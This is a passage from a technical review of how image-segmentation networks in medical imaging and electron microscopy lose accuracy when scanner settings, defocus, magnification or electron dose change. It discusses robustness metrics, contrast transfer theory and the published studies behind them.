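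Güllmar and colleagues' maps for TractSeg show how averaging changes the shape of real results. They tilted the scans of seven volunteers by up to 16° around two axes. Matching bundles on the left and right of the brain responded to sideways tilt in mirror-image ways, so the average over all 72 bundles looked symmetrical even though the maps of individual bundles did not. The best nodding angle was negative for one volunteer, positive for two, and close to zero for three. Averaging over people with different best angles gives a lower and broader peak than their individual maps have, so the network seems less sensitive to angle than it is for any one person.

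These TractSeg scores indicate only relative quality. There were no expert masks, so Güllmar and colleagues combined each volunteer's 289 masks into a consensus and scored every mask against it. A mistake that the network made at every angle would become part of the consensus and would not lower the scores.

Benchmarks often average over kinds of image change as well. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two medical versions of the general-purpose Segment Anything model under 19 kinds of change, including noise, motion blur and artifacts specific to one type of scanner. It reports the average loss of IoU at each severity level. The loss rose steadily with severity, and most steeply for networks adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Those networks lost 0.028 at low severity and 0.065 at high severity.

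That looks like graceful failure, but the average could hide a collapse under one kind of change. If all 19 changes counted equally, a single change that lowered IoU by an extra 0.70 at high severity would raise the average loss by 0.70/19 = 0.037, which is the entire reported increase. Cui and colleagues also note that some changes cannot reach the highest severity level, so the averages at different levels may not cover the same set of changes. A separate curve for each kind of change would show whether any of them causes a collapse and which severity levels each one covers.

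Reporting the worst case is one way to keep a collapse visible. Agnihotri and colleagues rate each network by its lowest score across all corruptions, though they test only one severity level.

### Measures that create or conceal a drop

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network gives every pixel of an object a 0.55 probability of belonging to it, and every background pixel a probability of zero. At the next setting, the 0.55 falls to 0.45. Cross-entropy on the object's pixels rises only from 0.60 to 0.80, but the Dice score falls from 1 to 0 because the mask includes only pixels with a probability above 0.5 and so no longer contains any of the object.

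The drop is less severe when pixels differ in their probabilities. If the object's pixels are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, the same 0.10 decrease in probability raises the share of missed pixels from 12.5% to 37.5%, and Dice falls from 0.93 to 0.77. A histogram of the probabilities can therefore show signs of a collapse before it happens, in the form of a narrow cluster that approaches 0.5 as the setting changes.

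A soft Dice score, which uses the probabilities instead of the finished mask, lies between the two measures. In the example where the probabilities of all the object's pixels fall together, soft Dice drops from 0.71 to 0.62. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* trains its networks on a combination of soft Dice and cross-entropy but evaluates them with the ordinary Dice score, which can drop suddenly.

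The choice of measure depends on what people will do with the output. Someone who calculates a tumour's volume from the mask needs the Dice curve, while the probabilities are more informative for early warning of a failure. The shape of the curve may also depend on the measure, so the smooth rise in excess loss that Rangel DaCosta and Scott found in electron microscopy does not guarantee that Dice scores decline smoothly.

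The Dice formula can also create an artificial drop in images that do not contain the object. If both masks are empty, the formula gives 0/0. A common remedy is to add a tiny constant to the top and bottom of the fraction, so that a correctly empty mask scores 1. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the value in *Exact Dice Degradation Envelopes*, a single stray pixel lowers the score from 1 to about 0.000001. A little noise could therefore make the scores collapse even though the masks have barely changed. Leaving these images out of the Dice average and counting their false-positive pixels instead avoids the problem.

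### Settings too far apart to show a slope

Scores at three widely separated settings cannot show whether accuracy fell gradually or suddenly. Suppose a network scores 0.90 at the training setting, 0.89 ten steps away and 0.60 twenty steps away. The score may have fallen by 0.029 at each of the last ten steps, or by 0.29 at one of them.

Halving the interval shows which of these happened. On a steady slope, each half contains about half of the loss, so the score at the fifteenth step is about 0.745. At a cliff, one half contains all of the loss, however many times the tester halves the interval. The tester can stop when the remaining interval is smaller than the precision with which the instrument holds its setting. A loss that still fits inside that interval is abrupt for practical purposes, because ordinary variation in the instrument could cause all of it.

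The spacing between test conditions that suits one network may be too coarse for another. Güllmar and colleagues rotated the scans for DeepMedic in steps of 20°. For TractSeg, they used steps of 2° within a narrower range, because preliminary tests had shown that the Dice score fell rapidly beyond 20° in either direction. Steps of 20° would have left no measurements between the centre of TractSeg's usable range and its edge.

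*Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* publishes scores at individual severity levels, which makes it possible to locate a drop. Under increasing Gaussian noise, the whole-tumour Dice score of its Attention U-Net, a variant whose skip connections suppress parts of the image that seem irrelevant, changes as follows:

| Noise level | Dice score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 0.486 |
| 5 | 0.089 |

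More than half of the total loss occurs between levels 2 and 3. The drop is steep, but the levels are also far apart. The noise strength runs from 0.15 to 1.40 times the image's standard deviation. If the five levels are evenly spaced, each step adds 0.31, and the score could decline gradually within that interval. The average of 0.486 is also ambiguous. Every image might score near 0.5, or half might still score 0.98 while the network misses the tumour completely in the rest. Scores for individual images at a few noise strengths between levels 2 and 3 would resolve both uncertainties.

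The levels may also be unevenly spaced, like Mielcarz and colleagues' noise strengths. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, measured the signal-to-noise ratio of their corrupted street scenes. For speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter parts of the image, the ratios at the five levels were 17.0, 14.5, 9.8, 7.9 and 5.8. The step from level 2 to level 3 is about twice as large as any other.

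Cui and colleagues reduce this problem by defining the levels through structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 when two images are identical. Level 1 covers values from 0.90 to 0.98, level 2 from 0.80 to 0.89, and so on down to 0.50 at level 5. For each kind of change, they use a computer search to find the strength that produces the required similarity. This makes the levels more comparable across different changes, but they are not equal steps in an instrument's setting.

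### Starting scores that flatter a poor network

To compare networks, researchers often reduce each curve to a single number, and the way they treat the starting score can reverse the ranking. Kamann and Rother tested networks on almost 400,000 street scenes and everyday photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. They measure errors by the degradation D = 1 − mIoU, where mIoU is the IoU averaged over classes. They then compare a network f with a reference network in two ways, adding up the severity levels s:

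CD = Σ_s D_s(f) / Σ_s D_s(ref)

rCD = Σ_s [D_s(f) − D_clean(f)] / Σ_s [D_s(ref) − D_clean(ref)]

Corruption degradation (CD) counts all the errors on corrupted images, while relative corruption degradation (rCD) counts only the errors that the corruption adds. For both, a value below 100% means that the network did better than the reference.

Their results for motion blur show that the two can conflict. The reference network, ICNet, is fast but less accurate, and GSCNN is the most accurate on clean images.

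| | ICNet | GSCNN |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU on clean images | 0.659 | 0.809 |
| Average mIoU with motion blur | 0.458 | 0.589 |
| Loss | 0.201 | 0.220 |
| Share of the clean score kept | 69% | 73% |
| CD | 100% | 76% |
| rCD | 100% | 110% |

GSCNN is much more accurate than ICNet on the blurred images, but rCD ranks it lower. rCD measures only how much accuracy each network loses to blur, and GSCNN loses slightly more, though from a much higher start. GSCNN is still the better of the two for blurred images.

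*Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models* (Schiappa, Azad and colleagues, 2023) uses "relative" differently. It defines relative robustness as the share of the clean score that remains, and absolute robustness as 1 minus the drop in score. On the motion blur results, GSCNN would score higher on this relative measure (0.73 against 0.69) and ICNet on the absolute one (0.80 against 0.78). Kamann and Rother's relative and absolute measures give the opposite rankings. A reader therefore has to check the formula before comparing figures from different studies.

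Dividing by the clean score can also make a weak network look better than a strong one. In a hypothetical example, a network that falls from 0.40 to 0.36 keeps 90% of its score, while one that falls from 0.90 to 0.72 keeps 80% but still scores twice as high as the first.

Schiappa and colleagues found a similar case among seven recent segmentation models. Painter had the highest robustness scores for outlining individual objects but the lowest average precision (a score for finding and outlining the objects correctly). It lost 0.05 on average and kept 82% of its clean score, which implies a clean score of about 0.28. A version of another model, MaskDINO, lost 0.09 and kept 81%, which implies a clean score of about 0.47. After these losses, MaskDINO would still average about 0.38 and Painter about 0.23. Schiappa and colleagues describe Painter as a compelling choice because of its resilience,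 but these figures support that only for someone who values stability above accuracy.

The choice of measure also affects whether more accurate networks appear more robust. Kamann and Rother used CD, which measures errors on corrupted images, and rCD, which measures the accuracy lost relative to clean images. Among versions of one design, DeepLabv3+, those with higher clean scores usually did better on both measures. Among unrelated designs, CD mostly improved as the clean score rose, but rCD became slightly worse.

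Networks with nearly equal scores on clean images can still have different degradation curves. Kamann and Rother replaced one module of DeepLabv3+ with another that an automated search had selected for its accuracy on clean images. In their largest version of the network, the replacement barely changed the mIoU on clean images, from 0.786 to 0.788, but lowered it from 0.149 to 0.073 on images with Gaussian noise and from 0.402 to 0.320 on JPEG-compressed images.

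A network may not perform best at its training setting on a given set of images. One version of DeepMedic scored 0.74 on an unmodified scan from another collection, which stored its images in a different orientation, and 0.94 after Güllmar and colleagues rotated the scan by about 90°. If a tester took 0.74 as the baseline, the curve would leave out much of the loss. When accuracy peaks away from the unmodified images, that is a reason to look for such a mismatch and correct it before measuring anything else.

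CD and rCD both add up results across severity levels, so neither can show the shape of a curve. A network that scores 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 has the same total as one that scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. Kamann and Rother also leave out the two highest levels for noise because its effect is so strong. Their noise figures therefore cover a smaller part of the scale than their blur figures. Publishing the score of every image at every setting, including the clean one, would let readers calculate any measure they need and see where the losses occur.

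## Predicting the loss from the physics of the instrument

A degradation curve covers only the settings that someone has tested. Testers would need far fewer images if they could calculate which settings will harm a network. Rangel DaCosta and Scott tried this for high-resolution transmission electron microscopy (HRTEM), which sends a beam of electrons through a specimen a few nanometres thick and can show individual rows of atoms. Their December 2025 study compares the losses of thousands of networks with two numbers calculated from the microscope's optics. It provides the strongest evidence so far that segmentation networks can lose accuracy gradually when an instrument's settings change.

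### How defocus and aberrations alter the image

An image is a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine. The spatial frequency q of a pattern is its number of stripes per nanometre, so stripes 0.2 nm apart, about the distance between atomic planes in many metals, have q = 5 nm⁻¹. A thin specimen absorbs few electrons. It mainly shifts the phase of the electron wave, which a camera cannot record. Defocus and the imperfections of the lens, called aberrations, convert these phase shifts into differences in brightness, but they do so better at some frequencies than at others. The contrast transfer function describes how well:

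T(q) = A(q) · E(q) · sin χ(q)

The aperture function A is 1 for frequencies that the microscope's aperture lets through and 0 for the rest. The envelope E weakens fine detail, because the electrons differ slightly in energy and do not all come to a focus at the same distance. The aberrations determine χ. For defocus d and spherical aberration C_s, which makes the outer part of the lens focus at a different distance from the centre,

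χ(q) = π·λ·d·q² + ½·π·C_s·λ³·q⁴

Here λ is the wavelength of the electrons, 0.00197 nm at the 300 kV used in the study. If defocus is the only aberration, stripes 0.2 nm apart come through as follows:

| Defocus (nm) | sin χ | Stripes 0.2 nm apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Invisible |
| 5 | 0.70 | Clear |
| 10 | 1.00 | At full strength |
| 20 | 0.05 | Almost invisible |
| 25 | −0.66 | Clear, with dark and bright reversed |

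Stripes with other spacings disappear and swap light for dark at other values of defocus, so refocusing changes the image's texture as well as its sharpness.

Spherical aberration can partly compensate for defocus of the opposite sign. With C_s = 25 µm and a defocus of −7 nm, the magnitude of sin χ stays above 0.7 for spacings from 0.22 down to 0.09 nm, a range microscopists call a passband. Without the spherical aberration, the passband would end at 0.14 nm.

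The envelope in the study is E(q) = exp(−(πλδ)²·q⁴/2), where the focal spread δ is 1 nm. It has little effect on stripes 0.2 nm apart (E = 0.99), weakens those 0.1 nm apart (0.83), and nearly removes those 0.05 nm apart (0.05).

### Two numbers for comparing settings

Rangel DaCosta and Scott compare the transfer function T of the training images with the transfer function T′ of the test images. They first calculate the information content of each setting:

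ε = ∫|T|² dq / ∫|E|² dq

This is the share of the detail allowed by the envelope that reaches the image. The difference Δε = ε′ − ε is negative when the test images carry less information than the training images. The second number is the information overlap:

σ = ∫|T|·|T′| dq / ∫|T|² dq

It is high when the test setting transmits strongly at the frequencies that were strong in training. The published expression for T has an extra factor of 2, which would let ε rise to 4. This factor must be removed to keep ε, a fraction, between 0 and 1. It does not affect σ.

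Suppose there are only three frequency bands, all of equal size:

| | Coarse detail | Medium detail | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Training transfer, without sign | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Test transfer, without sign | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The squares of the envelope add up to 1.00 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 1.80, those of the training transfer to 1.01, and those of the test transfer to 0.36, so ε = 1.01/1.80 = 0.56, ε′ = 0.36/1.80 = 0.20 and Δε = −0.36. The products of training and test transfer add up to 0.18 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.42, so σ = 0.42/1.01 = 0.42. The network learned mostly from coarse detail, which the test images hardly contain.

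If we swap the training and test settings, Δε becomes +0.36 and σ becomes 0.42/0.36 = 1.17. The sum of products is the same, but the divisor is now the smaller information content. The richer images therefore contain most of the information that a network trained on the poorer images uses, while a network trained on the richer images loses much of the information it uses when tested on the poorer ones.

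By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the overlap σ cannot exceed √(ε′/ε), which is 0.60 in the original example. A large fall in information content therefore means the overlap must be small, and the overlap can exceed 1 only when the test images carry more information than the training images.

For defocus alone, with no aperture limit, the integral for ε has a simple solution:

ε = ½·(1 − exp(−(d/δ)²))

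With a focal spread of 1 nm, ε is 0 in exact focus, 0.32 at a defocus of 1 nm, and practically 0.50 from 2 nm onwards. The following values are for a network trained at 10 nm:

| Test defocus (nm) | Δε | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1 | −0.18 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | −0.39 | 0.35 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
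| −10 | 0 | 1.00 |

The overlap drops to about 0.81 within 2 nm of the training setting. It then stays between 0.81 and 0.85 until the microscope is almost in focus, where it falls to zero. The two numbers therefore give a clear warning about images taken close to focus, but they hardly distinguish a 5 nm shift from a 10 nm shift.

### Eleven settings of defocus

The first experiment used simulated images of cadmium selenide nanoparticles on a thin carbon film. Each specimen had one to five round particles with radii between 1 and 2.5 nm. Rangel DaCosta and Scott also simulated the particles without the film and derived the reference masks from the phase of the electron wave, so the masks do not depend on a human annotator. They used one set of structures for training and another for testing.

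They made a dataset at every 5 nm of defocus from −25 to +25 nm, with individual images scattered around each value by about 1 nm. For each of the eleven datasets, they trained 20 networks at each of 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size, 3,520 networks in total. Every network was a U-Net with about 14 million weights, trained on 512 images, not counting rotated and mirrored versions. They tested each network on all eleven datasets after every pass through its training data.

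Networks did best on images whose defocus was similar in magnitude to that of their training images. The sign mattered little. A network trained at −10 nm did almost as well at +10 nm, even though this change turns dark stripes bright. The overlap σ reflects this result because it ignores the sign of T. The networks may have learned to look for regular stripes, which stay regular when dark and bright are swapped. An earlier study from the same group, *A robust synthetic data generation framework for machine learning* (Rangel DaCosta, Sytwu and colleagues, 2023), supports this explanation. It found that networks outlined particles more consistently where the stripes of the crystal lattice were visible.

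Images at zero defocus were the hardest for nearly all networks, including those trained on them. Because of the 1 nm scatter, some of these images are slightly out of focus, and the formula for ε gives the set an average information content of 0.21, compared with 0.50 for the other ten datasets. Networks trained on these images learned slowly and ended with a high loss. Yet they generalised best, and almost all did better on other datasets than on their own, the same asymmetry as in the three-band example.

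That does not make zero defocus a good choice for training. Excess loss is a network's loss on shifted images minus its loss on images like those it was trained on, so it makes a network that already does poorly on the latter look robust. Relative corruption degradation (rCD) has the same flaw.

The optical explanation fits the networks trained at +5 and +10 nm less well. They generalised worse than others and got worse late in training, a sign that they were fitting peculiarities of their training images. Neither ε nor σ distinguishes +10 from −10 nm. Rangel DaCosta and Scott suggest that the cause may be the arrangement of the specimen, because the beam always meets the particles before the carbon film.

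Testing a network before it is fully trained could make it look more robust than the finished version will be. After eight passes through the training data, most networks did about equally well at all settings. Differences between settings became clear only as the networks approached their best performance.

### Random combinations of aberrations

In the second experiment, Rangel DaCosta and Scott varied several aberrations together:

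| | Defocus experiment | Aberration experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 3,520 | 4,096 |
| What varied | Defocus, from −25 to +25 nm | Defocus up to 15 nm, spherical aberration up to 0.1 mm, coma, and twofold and threefold astigmatism |
| Length of training | 128 passes | Until the loss fell to 0.05, or at most 32 passes |
| Test settings | The same 11 for every network | Up to 32 random combinations per network |

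Most random combinations would have had similar values of ε and σ, as most rows of the defocus table do. To cover a wider range, the study added training sets along eight passbands, where defocus and spherical aberration partly compensate for each other.

Of the 4,096 networks, 3,745 reached a loss of 0.1 and 3,089 reached 0.05. Those 3,089 provided 72,864 tests at settings other than their own. About a quarter of the planned tests are missing, mainly because computations ran out of time.

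When Rangel DaCosta and Scott plotted the losses against σ and Δε, they found a smooth pattern:

- With σ close to 1 and Δε close to 0, networks did about as well as on images like their training images.
- With a large positive Δε, some did better.
- As σ fell, or when Δε was strongly negative, the loss rose.

The region with high overlap and a positive Δε is called a zone of stability. A network trained on information-poor images can therefore often cope with richer ones, but not the other way round.

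Training stopped at a loss of about 0.05, so these networks started from nearly the same loss. This removes much of the distortion that made networks trained at zero defocus look so good. A network's loss could therefore fall by no more than about 0.05, but it could rise by far more. The comparison excludes the 1,007 networks that never reached 0.05. Many of them were probably trained on information-poor images, since networks learned faster and better as ε increased. The map may therefore be least informative about the kind of training images for which the theory predicts the best generalisation.

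An earlier result from a different task is also consistent with the importance of information content. Förster, Castan and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach for determining the chiral indices of carbon nanotubes*, trained networks to identify the atomic structure of nanotubes in simulated HRTEM images. The networks made fewer errors when the bright and dark fringes at the tube's edges had stronger contrast. These images were within the training range, so the result supports the link between contrast and accuracy but not the predictions for shifted settings.

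### Where a smooth pattern can still hide a cliff

Rangel DaCosta and Scott conclude that networks "gracefully and smoothly fail" as imaging conditions change. Their map supports this when σ and Δε measure the shift. But microscopists adjust defocus in nanometres, and near focus a small adjustment changes both σ and Δε a lot.

For the network trained at 10 nm, reducing the test defocus from 5 to 2 nm lowers σ only from 0.85 to 0.81, but reducing it further to 0.5 nm lowers σ to 0.35. If the loss depends smoothly on σ, it could change little over the first 3 nm and then rise steeply over the next 1.5 nm. The loss would look abrupt when plotted against defocus, but someone who calculated σ could predict it.

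The defocus experiment cannot show how steep this drop is. Its datasets are 5 nm apart in defocus, so the whole drop could occur between two of them, and the 1 nm scatter within each dataset would blur it. The specimen's thickness would also make the drop more gradual, because the carbon film alone is 2 to 8 nm thick and the whole specimen cannot be in focus at once. The formula for T ignores this effect because it treats the specimen as a flat sheet. A test with steps of 0.5 nm between −3 and +3 nm, and less scatter within each dataset, would show the shape of the drop.

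The smooth pattern is in the cross-entropy averaged over a whole dataset, which can also hide sudden failures in individual masks. This matters here because the particles are small. A particle with a radius of 1 nm covers about 2% of the simulated area of 12.8 by 12.8 nm. The study's version of cross-entropy runs from 0 to 1, so missing this particle completely would add only a few hundredths to the image's loss, but the Dice score would fall to 0 if it were the only particle in the image.

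The loss is only partly predictable. The study shows the direction in which the loss tends to change, but it gives no equation for calculating the expected loss from σ and Δε, and it reports no prediction error for new networks. A user who calculates σ = 0.6 knows that the network is at risk, but not whether its masks will still be good enough.

### Simulated and real micrographs

Both experiments use only simulated images, and networks trained on such images may not score as well on real ones. Rangel DaCosta and colleagues (2023) tested such networks on three sets of real micrographs with masks drawn by experts. One group of networks, trained on 8,000 simulated images of gold particles, typically exceeded an F1 score of 0.95 on simulated test images within three passes through the training data. Their best F1 scores on real images were 0.92 for large gold particles, 0.81 for small gold particles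 and 0.65 for cadmium selenide. Part of the gap may come from the masks, because the experts' masks follow different rules from those calculated for the simulated images.

In the same study, accuracy on real micrographs varied strongly and irregularly with the defocus of the simulated training images, and did not follow the orderly pattern seen in the simulations. Chance differences between networks may explain some of the irregularity, because each condition had only about five networks, compared with 20 for each combination of settings in the later defocus experiment. The result is still the closest available check with real micrographs, and it is a reason for caution about assuming that accuracy changes smoothly.

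A related technique gave more encouraging results on a real microscope. *Real-Time Atomic-Resolution Electron Phase Imaging without Probe Calibration via Ptychography-Supervised Learning* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that reconstructs images of a specimen from the diffraction patterns that a scanning electron beam produces. The network was trained on data from a gold–palladium specimen at a defocus of 30 nm, then applied without retraining to nanoparticles of another alloy at defocus values from 0 to 40 nm. Near 30 nm, its images agreed best with those of a slower, established method, and they remained usable over the whole range. At 0 nm, the largest shift, the two methods still agreed on details down to 0.077 nm.

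This supports gradual decline on real data, but it does not test the weak point of HRTEM, which is its loss of contrast in focus. The training targets came from an established form of ptychography, a method that combines many diffraction patterns and keeps its contrast in focus. *Beyond Contrast Transfer* (Varnavides, Bekkevold and colleagues, 2025) reports calculations of strong transfer for ptychography both in and out of focus. A network that works at zero defocus with such data could still fail on an in-focus HRTEM image, where a thin specimen almost disappears. The network also reconstructed images instead of labelling pixels, so its output could decline gradually where a segmentation mask would change suddenly.

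### What the transfer function leaves out

The contrast transfer function describes how much signal reaches the image but not how much noise accompanies it, so Varnavides and colleagues warn that it can overestimate what a microscope achieves at low electron doses. They propose using the signal-to-noise ratio at each spatial frequency instead. They estimate this by reconstructing the same object many times with different random noise, then dividing the average signal at each frequency by its variation between reconstructions. Their calculations are for scanning microscopes, but HRTEM images also contain noise from the random arrival of electrons.

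Rangel DaCosta and Scott kept the dose at 300 electrons per square ångström, where the number arriving in each square ångström varies randomly by about √300, or 6%. At 75 electrons it varies by 12%, so the noise is twice as large relative to the signal and may hide a weakly transmitted frequency. Because ε and σ do not change with the dose, they could not be used to predict the effect of lowering it.

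Rangel DaCosta and Scott also kept the pixel size fixed and used a single network design. Their experiments do not show whether networks with other designs, or networks trained on much larger collections, would respond in the same way. Some other changes fit into the theory more easily. They expect that detector blur could enter T as another factor, and that the envelope could include vibration and drift. However, if two microscopes have very different envelopes, values of ε and σ that indicate a safe shift on one may not indicate a safe shift on the other.

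### When the specimen changes

A microscopist may also image a material other than the one in the training images. This is a population shift, not an acquisition shift, but the optics still matter because each crystal concentrates its signal at a few spatial frequencies. The widest-spaced atomic planes that produce strong stripes are 0.209 nm apart in copper and 0.235 nm apart in silver. If defocus is the only aberration and increases from 10 to 20 nm, sin χ falls from 0.99 to 0.30 for the copper planes but only from 0.90 to 0.79 for the silver ones. The overlap σ is 0.85 for both metals because its formula does not include the specimen.

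Rangel DaCosta and Scott therefore tried multiplying T by a weight for each frequency, which they calculated from the atomic structure of the particles. They trained another 4,608 networks on particles with various crystal structures, including copper, silver, silicon, diamond and two iron and cobalt oxides:

| Training images | Networks |
|---|---|
| Different materials on carbon | 2,048 |
| Different materials on silicon nitride | 2,048 |
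| Different crystal structures, all made of zinc or zinc sulphide | 512 |

The last group separates the arrangement of the atoms from their chemistry, because heavier elements scatter electrons more strongly. Every image had the same spherical aberration and one of four defocus values between about −10 and −16 nm.

The weighted versions of ε and σ did not produce a smooth or consistent pattern, even in the group with controlled chemistry, possibly because the weights were averaged over all directions, which discards the crystal's symmetry. Weights that kept the directions did no better. The transfer function organised the results well when only the aberrations changed, but these results show that it does not predict what happens when the atoms change. They do not show that networks fail abruptly on new materials.

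This limits what a laboratory can conclude from a favourable value of σ. A laboratory that trained a network on cadmium selenide and now images silver needs separate tests on silver, even at the original microscope settings. Rangel DaCosta and Scott also tried two measures that do not rely on a model of the microscope. One measures the difference between datasets and the other measures the curvature of the network's loss, but neither yet gives a calibrated forecast.

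### Using the calculation in a laboratory

For a familiar specimen and a constant dose, ε and σ can still reduce the number of tests. A microscopist can calculate both for every combination of defocus and aberrations that the instrument is likely to produce, then simulate test images for a few combinations with high, medium and low overlap. The Dice scores on those images show how that network's accuracy varies with ε and σ. If the scores remain acceptable down to σ = 0.7, for example, the microscopist can concentrate further tests on settings near that value.

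The calculation is only as reliable as the measured defocus. For the network trained at 10 nm, mistaking a defocus of 1 nm for 2 nm would give a σ of 0.81 instead of 0.61. The same error between 15 and 16 nm would hardly matter. It is therefore safer near focus to calculate σ for the whole range of possible defocus values and plan for the lowest σ.

Other instruments need a different calculation. For FLAIR scans, a tester could use the signal equation to calculate the contrast between lesions and white matter at each setting and compare it with the contrast in the training scans. Posselt and colleagues did not directly compare contrast with the loss in their stress test, so it is an open question whether contrast would predict the size of the loss.

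## Shifts that cause steep or sudden failure

Rangel DaCosta and Scott's optical theory treats pixel size, electron dose and image processing as fixed. A network can lose much of its accuracy when any of these changes, even if the specimen and lens settings stay the same. It is harder to tell whether the loss is sudden, because most experiments compared only a few widely separated settings.

### Features of an unfamiliar size

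A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, each multiplying a pixel at a fixed distance from the filter's centre. The network slides the same filter over the whole image, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. Sliding the filter does not help when the pattern changes size, because enlarging the image moves parts of the pattern under different weights.

A filter might consist of a single row of twelve weights: three of +1, three of −1, and the same six again. Over stripes three pixels wide, with bright pixels of value 1 and dark pixels of value 0, its response reaches 6 when the bright stripes line up with the positive weights. Doubling the magnification makes each stripe six pixels wide. The bright pixels always cover as many positive as negative weights, so the response is 0 at every position. Downsampling inside the network would shrink the stripes back to three pixels,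 but training has fitted the filters at that level to other patterns.

Sytwu, DaCosta and Scott (2024), in *Generalization Across Experimental Parameters in Neural Network Analysis*, measured the effect on real micrographs. They imaged gold particles about 5 nm across at four magnifications and nearly the same dose, and used hand-drawn masks. For each magnification they trained five networks, all variants of the U-Net, and tested them on all four sets. The widest-spaced atomic planes in gold are about 0.235 nm apart, which gives these sizes in pixels:

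| Magnification | Pixel size (nm) | Stripe spacing (pixels) | Particle width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000× | 0.042 | 5.6 | 119 |
| 205,000× | 0.033 | 7.1 | 152 |
| 260,000× | 0.026 | 9.0 | 192 |
| 330,000× | 0.020 | 11.8 | 250 |

Dice scores fell when the magnification differed from the one used in training, and they fell further as the difference in pixel size grew. The loss also depended on the direction of the change. Networks trained at 0.042 nm per pixel did extremely poorly at 0.020 nm, while those trained at 0.020 nm lost less accuracy at 0.042 nm.

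Feature size alone does not explain this asymmetry. In *Generalization Across Experimental Parameters in Machine Learning Analysis*, an earlier version of the study, Sytwu, DaCosta and Scott (2023) attributed it to the physics of the image. At low magnification, particles stand out more by their overall darkness, and at high magnification the network has to depend more on the stripes. In the 2024 version, Sytwu and colleagues instead attributed it to how they prepared the images. They divided each image by its standard deviation, which was smaller at low magnification because the carbon background varied less there. Dividing by a smaller number made particles stand out more in the low-magnification images. On either explanation, a network trained on low-magnification images could rely on a contrast that is much weaker at high magnification.

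Another of their experiments helps to separate the effect of particle size from that of stripe spacing. They trained networks on gold particles averaging 2.2, 5 or 10 nm across, all at 0.020 nm per pixel, so the stripe spacing stayed the same. All the networks did equally well on the 5 nm and 10 nm particles. Doubling the particle width therefore did no harm, and the loss at other magnifications more likely came from the stripes or the contrast.

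Results varied more on the 2.2 nm particles, where networks trained on larger particles did worse than those trained on 2.2 nm particles. Sytwu and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to rely on the darkness of thicker particles. Annotation errors may also have lowered some scores. In one image, the networks marked two particles that the annotator had missed. The network trained on 2.2 nm particles produced the cleaner mask but scored 0.760, compared with 0.773 for the one trained on 10 nm particles.

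Changing the material had uneven effects. Networks trained on gold or silver did well on gold but much worse on cadmium selenide, while those trained on cadmium selenide did fairly well on gold. In general, networks transferred better from images that are hard to interpret to easy ones than the reverse. Rangel DaCosta and Scott later found a similar asymmetry between information-poor and information-rich settings.

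A user who suspects a problem with feature size can compare the pixel sizes recorded in the image files, then resize a failing image to the pixel size of the training data. If the mask recovers, feature size was probably the main cause, though shrinking an image also averages out some noise. If the mask recovers only partly, the remaining error may come from differences in contrast, which can also change with magnification and which resizing cannot remove.

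### Noise that is unfamiliar, and noise that hides the object

Sytwu and colleagues also compared three doses, 80, 423 and 884 electrons per square ångström, using 5 nm gold particles at 0.020 nm per pixel. They had not calibrated the screen that measured the dose, so the absolute doses are unreliable, but they are all off by the same factor. The noise relative to the signal is 3.3 times as high at the lowest dose as at the highest.

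Every network lost accuracy at doses other than the one it was trained on. Networks tended to mark too much of the image as particle when the dose was higher than in training, and too little when it was lower. The division by the standard deviation could cause this pattern. If noise causes most of the variation in an image, a detail that is one standard deviation above the background at the lowest dose is 2.3 standard deviations above it at the middle dose and 3.3 at the highest. A network trained to mark faint details may then also mark irregularities in the carbon film, while one trained on clear images may miss the faint details in a noisy image.

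This failure affects particle sizes measured from the masks. A mask with 20% too much area makes a round particle seem 10% wider and 31% larger in volume. If the dose changes during an experiment, particles may appear to grow or shrink. If particles that should be stable change in measured size with the dose, this failure may be the cause.

At a low enough electron dose, no network can outline a particle because the image lacks the necessary information. Larsen, Lomholdt and colleagues (2023) looked for this limit in *Quantifying Noise Limitations of Neural Network Segmentations in High-Resolution Transmission Electron Microscopy*. They recorded a gold particle on cerium oxide while raising the dose per image from 10 to over 1,000 electrons per square ångström. They compared the area of each mask with that of the mask from the last and clearest image, because the particle drifted too much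 to compare masks pixel by pixel.

One study tested a U-Net and an MSD-net, both trained on simulated images. An MSD-net keeps the image at full resolution and spaces out its filter weights to cover wider areas. The MSD-net began to detect the particle at a dose of 20 to 30 electrons per square ångström and marked all of it at about 200. Between those doses, its masks could help locate the particle but not measure it.

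The two designs, both trained on doses of 100 and above, differed most below that range. The MSD-net still marked a substantial part of the particle there, but the U-Net worked only within the training range. The MSD-net marked half the full area at a dose about 70% lower than the U-Net needed. Since the U-Net marked the whole particle at 200, most of its loss occurred within roughly a twofold change in dose, at the edge of its training range. The scoring may have steepened this decline, because the masks included only pixels with a probability of at least 0.9.

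Larsen and colleagues describe a sudden step as the ideal curve because the network would then find the whole particle down to the lowest usable dose. If a microscopist can keep the dose safely above that step, such a network would be better than one that loses part of the particle each time the dose drops.

They also trained both designs on doses from 10 to 10,000, to separate the effect of unfamiliar noise from that of a signal that is too weak. At doses between 40 and 100, the MSD-net then marked about 50% more area, so part of its earlier loss came from unfamiliar noise. The extra training did not lower the dose at which the particle first became visible, or the dose needed for a full mask, which was about 200 and stayed there for several simulated versions of the camera. This suggests a limit in the images themselves, but every test used the same real particle, and another method might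 do better. The U-Net benefited less from low-dose training, because it then marked too much at high doses.

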